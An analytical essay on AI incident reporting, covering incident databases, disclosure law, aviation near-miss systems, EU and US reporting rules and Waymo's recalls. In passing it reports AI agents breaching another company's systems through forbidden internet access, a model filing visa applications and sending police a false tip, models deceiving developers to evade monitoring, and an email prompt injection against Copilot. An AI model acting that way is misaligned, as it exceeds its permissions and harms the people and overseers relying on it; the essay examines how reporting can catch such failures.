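The database grew by about 35% between November 2025 and September 2026, from 1,256 incidents to nearly 1,700. The 2025 count, which was backed by 6,163 news reports, comes from *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026).

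### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

That growth doesn't mean that AI became 35% more dangerous in ten months. The number of entries about a system depends on three things:

entries = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database

The databases record only incidents. If entries rise, people may be using the system more, it may be harming them more often, or reporters may be paying more attention.

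Suppose a famous chatbot has 800 million users and 40 entries in an incident database, while an obscure rival has 20 million users and 10 entries. The famous chatbot has four times as many entries, but the rival has ten times as many per million users (0.5 against 0.05). If reporters pick up one in ten of the famous chatbot's harms but only one in 50 of the rival's, the true totals are 400 and 500. That is 0.5 harms per million users for the famous chatbot and 25 for the rival, a rate 50 times as high.

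Nobody can do the last step for real chatbots, because nobody knows what share of harms the press finds. That share also changes. The hundredth deepfake scam is less newsworthy than the first, so entries about scams could fall while the scams spread. After a scandal, journalists look for similar cases, so entries may rise even if harm does not.

The databases can still show that a failure is possible, and a group of similar entries is a reason to look for a common cause. But they can't show whether safety is keeping pace with capability, because that requires a failure rate.

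### What workplace incidents can say about design

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to look for causes of incidents. They used the language model GPT-5 to pick out 286 incidents that happened at work, and it matched 214 of them to tasks on a list of 171. They also asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like for each task, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. They then had GPT-5 judge from the news reports whether the system had shown a trait that workers didn't want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait.

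By this test, unwanted traits contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. In one, a South African legal team wanted a practical research tool, but the one they used, Legal Genius AI, was imaginative and invented court cases for an urgent filing. The researchers attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices, although the counts they give (293 of 378) come to 78%.

"Attribute" is a strong word here, because the 197 surveyed developers did not build the systems that failed. The researchers blamed developers for a mismatch if these developers preferred the trait that the workers disliked. The result shows that developers and workers have different tastes, but only suggests that developers' tastes shaped a particular product.

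The 84% is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 84% of all workplace AI systems had traits that workers disliked, about the same share would appear among the incidents even if those traits had nothing to do with the harm. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the mismatched tasks, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", which describes almost any wrong answer.

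De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causes as an experiment would, and that the database over-represents newsworthy and American cases. They checked samples of the model's judgements and largely agreed with them, but they relied on the same news stories as the model, and an investigator with the failed system's logs might reach a different conclusion. The study also included only tasks done on a computer, so it offers little evidence about robots.

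An incident database is more useful as a source of design questions than as a measure of blame. A company that makes legal software could read the entries about court cases invented by AI tools and add a check that every case its own tool cites exists. The company could see that the check was worth having without knowing how often such tools invent cases.

### What listed companies tell investors

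Publicly traded companies already have to report important events to investors, but these filings contain little information about harm from AI. Between November 2022 and September 2025, companies listed in the United States made 7,856 AI-related filings in the category for important events. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as contracts and financial results, and safety rarely came up. This finding is based mainly on the filings' topics, not on a full analysis of their text.

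The companies did not necessarily break the law. American securities law requires them to disclose material information, which is roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. Even a death can have almost no effect on the share price of a company worth a trillion dollars. Companies may also warn in general terms that their AI could cause harm, without naming any case.

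*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, draw on its 2023 rule about cyberattacks to define material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures and major service outages. Such a rule would make more failures public, but disclosure would still depend on their cost to investors. An outage that stopped sales for a day would be an obvious case for disclosure, unlike a warehouse robot breaking one worker's wrist.

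### Whether database entries change products

The AI Incident Database exists to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), reviews eight years of work and lists its achievements. The Guardian used the database's analysis to report on deepfake fraud, the OECD based a reporting framework partly on the database, and McGregor says it has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems. He does not name any product that a developer changed because of an entry.

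That is weak evidence that it never happens. The company whose robot punctured the can learned of the accident long before any editor did, so the people who could benefit from the database entry are at other companies. If an engineer at another warehouse read it and moved the aerosol cans out of the robots' reach, there would be no accident for the news to report. A company might also prefer not to disclose that it had learned of a danger from a public database, in case it failed to prevent the next accident.

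There are better reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the database come from civil society, not from the companies that have the technical details. Engineers can learn what went wrong from an entry assembled from news stories, but rarely why. By contrast, Anthropic acted on a disclosure directly from OpenAI.

### Why companies stay silent

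McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would run their own collections and share them. He now thinks liability is the main reason companies have not. To win damages, an injured person has to establish a harm, and a catalogue of AI incidents is by definition a catalogue of harms. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. An honest account of what failed and why, written to help engineers fix it, may be the evidence the injured person's lawyer is looking for.

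The legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits are pending. Courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore face the greatest legal risk from documenting them.

Many companies keep records that serve part of the same purpose under other names, such as bug reports and user complaints. McGregor advises companies to build on these by collecting incidents internally and having their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. At the car-parts plant, for instance, the developer's engineers might receive an instruction to slow the arm whenever it moves over the floor in front of the bin, but no written account of the person it nearly hit on the head.

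This could get more fixes made inside a company, but other developers would see neither the near miss nor the instruction. An injured worker might find it harder to show that the company had known about the danger. Without a record of the requirement's history, engineers could also easily delete it two years later, when nobody remembers why the arm slows down.

He advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and to label them as such. Governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies accept this because the reports help to protect them. Collecting reports of injuries caused by software would increase companies' liability, so they would fight it harder. The advice is politically realistic, but starting with security incidents would leave out the injuries and bad advice that make up much of the harm, at least until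 a second stage, which may never happen.

### How pilots report near misses

Aviation has a reporting system that addresses the fear of punishment, at least for individuals. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can use it to report unsafe events. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA does not tell the FAA who reported.

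The FAA does not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If it learns of the violation from another source, it will normally waive the fine or suspension of the pilot's licence, provided that the violation was not deliberate, the person filed within ten days and they had not broken the rules in the past five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports and may call the reporter for more detail. They then remove names and other identifying details. If a report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it. They also publish the accounts in a searchable database and discuss some in a newsletter. NASA warns that the totals cannot show how common any problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

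This is one of several channels. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the FAA, for different groups of aviation workers. They also describe a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and airliners reached the FAA's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other sources contributed, and air traffic staff added detail to 7% of the reports that had already come from another source. AI may need a similar mixture of sources, because the developer, the plant and the worker at the bin each have different information about a failure.

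The protection pilots get for reporting would be harder to offer AI developers. Pilots mainly fear losing their licence, which the FAA controls, so the FAA can ease that fear. AI developers mainly fear lawsuits, and no regulator can promise that an injured customer won't sue. Only a legislature can limit that risk, and it would do so partly at the customer's expense.

Pilots are also on board, so they notice most near misses and have a strong reason to want other crews warned, whereas a chatbot user may never learn that its advice was wrong. Airlines fly a small number of aircraft types for decades, so a lesson about one stays useful, but an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has analysed the report. Airlines also count their flights and hours, so aviation can check its voluntary reports against actual incident rates.

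An AI reporting system could yield more lessons from each near miss than NASA's does, because pilots report from memory, while a developer with good logs can see every step an agent took. This would require developers to keep those logs and be willing to send them.

A single reporting system usually fails if it is meant both to learn from failures and to punish them. Wei and Heim find that such systems are rare, because people who expect a fine do not report themselves. They suggest separate systems, one for learning and one for holding companies to account. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, and adding an independent agency to investigate the worst cases. It notes that voluntary reporting in health care has missed incidents and produced data that researchers can't compare.

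### What the law requires

Most of the new reporting laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Its duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment did not postpone the duties for makers of the largest general-purpose models.

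| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Sharing lessons with other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | At most 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No | No routine duty |
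| EU AI Act: largest general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Serious incidents, defined in the same way | "Without undue delay" | No | No routine duty |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only for some deception | None; the state will publish anonymous yearly totals |
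| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | No general duty | No routine duty |
| US federal steps of October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models, including an agent breaking its controls | "Immediately", by a process still in preparation | Yes, but voluntary | Encouraged, but voluntary |

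California sets a high threshold for reporting AI incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists unauthorised access to a model's weights as a trigger only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that trigger until someone was hurt. Another trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also lists a trigger that requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

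The report California requires is also very short. According to Goodwin, it has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to include the cause, the logs or the fix, so an investigator looking into the deleted customer database would have almost no evidence to use.

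New York's law defines frontier models by the computing power and money spent on training them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this definition misses much of the danger from agents, which depends on how freely they can act, where people use them and which tools they have. It also misses models that anyone can download, which their developers can't monitor. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads between devices) that changed its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang propose that everyone in the chain from developer to deployer share the duty to report.

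### The federal steps of October 2026

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the federal government's quick response after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for developers.

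NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "control incident" when an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and thereby breaches its operator's security, rules or safeguards. Nobody outside the company has to be affected, so an agent that escapes from its test and harms no one counts as an incident, although it would be a near miss if incidents were defined by harm. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

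This gives developers a clear reason to act before anyone gets hurt, but it covers only one kind of failure. The robot arm that halted next to a worker's head doesn't count, because it did what its operator had asked and broke no controls. The malicious email that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot doesn't count either, because NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions that an attacker instructed and leave them to ordinary cybersecurity. The announcement by NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts", so a developer that read only the announcement might report less.

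The practices are voluntary, but they include more than a notice. Hoefer lists tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the work resumes. That is close to what an investigator needs, and far more than California requires.

A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as hazard, misuse and safety incident and open a path to federal reporting, according to McGregor. NIST held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information and dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas that still need work.

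### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, about six months after California's law took effect. California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This fits the law's definition, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the breach met the deception trigger is arguable, but that trigger requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

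The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had written a stronger bill two years earlier, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Pho reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the breach.

A lower threshold alone would have changed little. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20–21 July and immediately said so publicly, so a 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen about two weeks after the announcement. California would have received a date and a short statement, and other developers would have learned nothing directly from the report. Starting in January 2027, California must publish anonymous, aggregated information once a year. If officials review an event just after one annual report, it will not appear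 until the next, and Cursor could run about 1,750 of its five-hour training cycles in that time.

The yearly totals will also share the main weakness of the public databases. Developers do not have to include usage figures in their reports, so if the number of reports doubles, the totals will not show whether models have become more dangerous.

GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities. But European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

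The best chance to prevent the breach came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw the first warning signs. No law in the table would have required a report. Under the federal practices, written five months later, the agents' forbidden internet access would probably count as a control incident, or at least a near miss.

It is less clear that a report to a government office in May would have helped, because the people who needed the warning worked at OpenAI. The year before, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, that it had formal incident response plans, thresholds for escalating warnings, and close coordination between its research, security and legal teams. A duty to report near misses might have done more good inside the company than outside it, because someone would have had to collect the warnings in one place and sign the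 report.

Another weakness of deadlines is that they start when the developer discovers the problem. Anthropic did not know about its January break-in until August, so a 15-day limit would not have started before then. Hoefer reports that Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. Most of that delay came before detection, so a legal deadline would shorten only the briefer period between detection and reporting.

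### GovAI's proposals and what they would cost

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Governments should

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover training, evaluation and internal use as well as public products;
- require independent investigations of the most serious events;
- make it easier to tell which agent, and whose, took an action;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly;
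- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Together these would have covered most of what went wrong in the Hugging Face case. The first two would have applied to the warnings in May. The fourth matters because OpenAI didn't recognise the agents as its own until four or five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. If the agents had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face might have known whom to call. The fifth would have mattered more if OpenAI had deleted its logs.

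Near misses would take the most work to report and review of anything on the list. At 300 near misses per injury, the imaginary warehouse fleet has about 2,190 a year. An official who spent half an hour on each would need 1,095 hours, more than half a working year, for one fleet that injures about seven people. The developer would spend even longer writing the reports. Trivial reports could also hide the important ones, just as false alarms hide the harmful conversations in a chatbot's logs.

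A government could limit the burden by asking for full reports only of events that were one step from a serious injury or a break-in, and for monthly counts of everything else. Companies should send the counts with a measure of activity, such as picks or agent-hours, so that officials can calculate rates. A robot company already has both numbers and could send them in minutes. It could still lower its reported rate by recording fewer near misses.

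Overlapping reporting rules create extra work without producing any knowledge. A developer that sells the same model in the EU, California and New York may have to meet three sets of deadlines for one event, and Illinois has passed a similar law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says California designed its reporting duty to accommodate future federal rules. A shared reporting form would be an easy improvement, and the federal practices already supply some of the definitions.

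Liability is the harder problem. If the law requires candid reports and lets anyone use them in court, companies will have their lawyers write them, and the reports will be of little use to engineers. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore also proposes safe harbours, and penalties for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reporting cheaper and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

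The objection to safe harbours is that they limit lawsuits, which compensate people and force documents into the open. The fear of being sued is also one of the few reasons a company has to care about bystanders who will never be its customers. A protection broad enough to make companies comfortable sharing their failures could leave an injured person with no way to show what happened.

American aviation law treats an investigation's conclusions differently from its facts, an approach that might work for AI. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which include its conclusions about the cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but courts can still hear the facts its investigators collected. For AI, the company's own analysis could get the same protection, while the logs, model versions and earlier complaints stayed available to the court. Companies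 would still worry that a report showed opposing lawyers where to look. The protection should also lapse if the company reports late or leaves out what it knew, much as pilots lose their own protection if they take more than ten days to report.

Nobody knows yet whether this would make AI companies more candid, so GovAI is right to suggest a trial first. The trial should judge success by whether reports give a cause and whether they lead other developers to find the same fault in their own systems. These would be better signs than the number of reports, since more reports could simply mean more paperwork.

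Independent investigation has a drawback too, since a government would have to compete with the companies that build frontier models to hire people who understand them. But there could be few cases. A team that handled five serious events a year could have investigated OpenAI's breach and Anthropic's four break-ins. It could have asked questions that a company is badly placed to ask about itself, such as whether pressure to finish the tests was one reason the warnings were ignored.

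The last recommendation may be the most important, and none of the laws in the table would fully achieve it. A regulator could receive every report on time and still not know whether any system had changed. When the FAA learns of a dangerous fault in an aircraft, it can order every airline that flies the type to fix it by a certain date, and any aircraft not fixed by then is barred from flying.

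## Driverless cars: whether a recorded failure becomes a fix that works

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must file a public report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report describes the defect, how the company learned of it and what it has done about it. If similar events continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. A recall therefore gives outsiders a dated description of a fix that they can compare with later events, and few of the AI reporting laws produce a similar record.

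Waymo owns its driverless taxis and updates their software remotely, so its recalls don't require taking the cars to a garage. It had already updated every affected car before it filed the recall over school buses, so the filing's value was in recording what the update was supposed to achieve.

### How the school-bus fault arose

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Cameras on Austin's school buses record cars that fail to stop, and after the school year began in August 2025 they recorded some of Waymo's driverless cars.

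Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features were harmless until a software release dated 20 August, which was meant to improve how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

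| Date | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known event caused by the fault | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule | 38 |
| 17 November | The last affected car gets the fix | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 79 |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant's mistake | 112 |
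| 25 March | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin | 184 |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles | 410 |

The early steps, from detecting the failure to sending out a fix, went fairly well. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, which led to no ticket. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often, and traced the increase to the new predictions. The fix reached the last car 18 days after the decision to make it, while the August release that caused the fault had taken about four weeks to reach most of the fleet. Waymo can evidently change its cars for safety at least as quickly as for other reasons.

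The regulator started with much less information. NHTSA opened its October inquiry after a news report of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It had one incident on file, but because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, it judged that there had very likely been others. At that pace, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the update.

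Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district said that five violations in November happened after an earlier software update. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were not working "as intended nor as quickly as required".

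The district's fines gave Waymo little reason to agree. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing and news reports, puts the tickets at $300 each. Even if all 19 violations Austin had documented by December had each led to a ticket, the fines would have totaled $5,700.

### Software causes and human ones

At 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next. After three other vehicles drove past the bus, the Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth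 vehicle passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A sixth vehicle followed.

The November fix could not have prevented this, because it dealt with cars that drove on to avoid blocking a bus, and this car drove on because a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. To prevent similar mistakes, Waymo might train its assistants differently or show them better images. It could also change the software so that a car stays put when its own sensors detect flashing red lights, whatever the assistant says. That would protect children from one person's error, though a car might then block the road behind a bus with faulty lights.

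The NTSB has established that the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, but it has not yet determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far. The cause might include the design of the question, the assistant's view of the scene or the rule that let the answer determine what the car did. School Bus Fleet also reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

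The recalled fault may not explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 tickets, all issued for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted at least 19 violations by December. Some of the others may not have led to tickets, but Waymo ran tests with the district to learn more about the buses' lighting patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was also a problem. If so, fixing the recalled fault may not be enough to stop the cars passing school buses.

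The NTSB opened its investigation in January, when the district had counted about two dozen violations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). It later added the violation of 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report will probably take 12 to 24 months. It may therefore not appear until 2027 or early 2028, and by then Waymo will have replaced the software involved many times. The report could still help other developers, because it should explain how the cars, the assistants and the company's procedures worked together.

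### Most incidents came after the fix, and Waymo reports no tickets since March

In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing its fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's new query will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query could end with NHTSA accepting the fix or demanding a new or wider recall, so opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

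"Most" also refers to the number of incidents rather than their rate, and the periods before and after the fix differ greatly in length. Suppose NHTSA had identified 100 incidents, 40 in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 60 in the 50 weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.2. The real rate may have fallen like this or not at all. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell, because the filing marks the company's count and the total as confidential.

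Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no school-bus tickets since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same statement. If accurate, it is fairly strong evidence that the fix works. The fault produced 12 tickets in 50 days in the autumn of 2025. There were about 20 weeks of school between the start of April and early November 2026, excluding the summer holidays, and the old rate would have produced about 34 tickets in that time. By the rule of three, zero tickets suggests that the rate has fallen by at least 90%.

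This calculation assumes that Waymo's cars met as many stopped buses as before, and that cameras and police caught the same share of violations. Tickets are an imperfect measure of violations, as the first known event shows. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations around its buses, which could mean that Waymo's cars committed none there or that nobody recorded any.

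NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. The November update may have removed one cause of the violations, while others remained until Waymo made further changes in the spring. In that case the feedback loop took at least 184 days, from 22 September to the violation of 25 March. That is more than three times the 56 days Waymo needed to find the fault and update every car. The December recall report says only that the fix followed "successful validation", not how many encounters with buses Waymo tested or what result would have counted as failure.

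Waymo could settle much of this by publishing monthly figures for how often its cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it illegally. It must have something close to these figures, since a rise in the rate led its engineers to the fault.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo handled another recurring fault differently, by restricting where its cars could drive. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and addressed the causes.

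The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo started installing it on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. A Waymo representative quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* called the freeway restriction and the recall voluntary.

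The restriction worked at once, but the software was less effective. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, when cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. None of these involved a collision or an injury. A day later, another car tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

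This time, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the department cited repeated incursions despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other cities. On 20 November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and ten days later it was still working on a final remedy.

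In June Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return. To get the ban lifted, it now has to persuade someone else that they are ready. Waymo must therefore show that its fix works, the sixth link of the chain, before it can earn money again.

Limiting operation reduces learning as well as revenue. Cars that stay off freeways produce no new evidence about closed freeway lanes, so Waymo has to rely on simulations, private tracks and recordings of past drives. These can show that a car now handles the lanes it mishandled before, but they are less likely to include the situations it will mishandle next, which is the argument for gradual release. A company can reduce this problem by returning a few cars to freeways with trained drivers at the wheel, who can brake if the software fails.

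Waymo also limited operation before it had a final fix for cars that drove onto flooded roads, the subject of NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In Austin, however, it refused the school district's request to pause around schools at certain hours. Avoiding freeways is simpler to program than avoiding school buses, which can appear on almost any street, but the district had not asked Waymo to avoid every bus. Waymo's better argument is that it believed its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers were. If so, a pause might have put children at greater risk by replacing some Waymo trips with trips by human drivers.

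### Waymo's record against human drivers

Cameras on Austin's school buses have recorded thousands of illegal passes in a school year, and officials say human drivers committed the vast majority. Only one of the vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January was Waymo's. But human drivers also make the vast majority of trips. If the cameras had filmed 5,000 violations and 24 were Waymo's, its share would be about 0.5%. Its cars would be safer than average only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo looked at how often people pass school buses, but the recall report does not give the figures.

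The comparison for crashes is much better developed. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. If they had kept driving 2 million miles a week, they would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026. The real total is probably higher, because the fleet grew from about 2,000 vehicles to 4,488 in that time.

In 2025 Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because there were few such crashes, but even its lower bound is a reduction. Waymo now claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats without an interval. If human drivers would have had 40 such crashes over the same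 distance and Waymo's cars had two, the reduction would be 95%, with an interval from about 82% to 99%.

These results deserve to be taken seriously, although Waymo did the analysis and has an interest in the outcome. Police records omit many minor collisions, so researchers estimating how often people crash must adjust for unreported crashes. This matters less for serious injuries, which are harder to hide. The human drivers in the comparison should also use the same kinds of road, because an estimate based on city streets would be a poor guide to freeways, where Waymo had less experience.

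Deaths are still too rare to support many conclusions. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would cause two to three deaths in 240 million miles. Even 240 million miles without a death would be slightly short of the 275 million that RAND's calculation requires.

A good average record also does not show that Waymo has corrected a particular fault. Its cars could prevent hundreds of collisions at junctions while continuing to pass stopped school buses, and the total would still look excellent. The average may help a passenger decide whether to take a robotaxi, but it does not show parents in Austin whether the cars now stop for school buses.

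### What the crash-reporting order collects

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and some crashes involving driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Reports give the date, place, vehicles, injuries, road conditions and a description of what happened.

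On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026).

Before June 2025, Waymo would have had to report a crash like this within one day and send an update after ten days. An amendment that month replaced both deadlines with a single report within five days. It also ended the requirement to report minor driverless crashes that caused about $1,000 of damage or less, and driver-assistance crashes whose only consequence was a towed car. The later deadline does little harm, since investigators take months. The damage threshold could mislead people, because a company's count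 of reported minor crashes may have fallen in the summer of 2025 even if its driving didn't change.

The order requires reports of crashes but not of traffic violations or near misses. No Waymo car hit anyone in the school-bus cases, so none required a crash report, including the one in which a student was still in the road. The eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 didn't require one either. Both faults that led to repeated recalls or inquiries were therefore absent from the main federal source of data on driverless crashes. NHTSA learned of the school-bus problem from the news, and Austin's school district could document it because its buses had cameras.

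The order does not require companies to report their cars' mileage either, so its totals cannot show whether one company's cars crash more often than another's. Waymo publishes its mileage by choice. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep details confidential, including the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Outside researchers need the software version to find out whether an update worked, and the description to understand why a crash happened.

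Recall reports are much more useful to other developers of driverless cars, who can read how a new way of predicting traffic interacted with a feature for giving way to buses, and check their own software for a similar conflict. A public report on each serious violation, with the software version and the number of similar encounters, would let them do the same for faults that never lead to a recall.

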